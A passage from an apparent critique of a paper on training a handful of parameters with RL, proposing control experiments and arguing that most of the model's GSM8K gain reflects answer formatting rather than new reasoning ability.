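- **A reward for format alone.** Reward answers in the right form whether or not they are correct. Any gain would come from presentation.
- **An invented task.** Train the same 13 numbers on a new cipher whose key fits in 208 bits, starting from a model that sometimes gets it right. If they learned it, their small number would be weaker evidence of a latent skill.
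- **New problems.** Test on problems written after Qwen's training data ended.
- **Random weights.** Train the same 13 numbers in an untrained network. This would almost certainly fail, since much larger updates left Olmo3-7B at 1.1% on GSM8K.

The first two matter most because they address the most likely alternative explanation and take little compute. The random-weights control would add little here, because nobody doubts that pretraining contributed something.

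### What was latent

The model could certainly do the arithmetic before this training. The best evidence is its untuned score of 76% to 92%, depending on the setup, although contamination could account for some of it. The 208-bit limit also supports this conclusion but is hardly needed.

The model probably also had the reasoning strategy already, though this is less certain. The base model's most likely answers were usually right, and RL with 16 numbers brought its sampled answers closer to them, which suggests that it already had a working method but used it inconsistently. The evidence is weaker for harder problems because the six-benchmark comparison may have used the wrong baseline. The strategy may also have come from different stages of training. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the Instruct model as already tuned with RL for mathematical reasoning, so results for that model can't show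 that the strategy came from pretraining.

Answer format is the best explanation for most of the rise from 76% to 91%. The model could already format its answers acceptably when prompted to, so this too was elicitation, but of a much less interesting skill than the paper's title suggests. The rise to 95% with 120 numbers is the strongest candidate for a real improvement in reasoning. That score is about 40 problems above the best untuned score, but the two come from different test setups.
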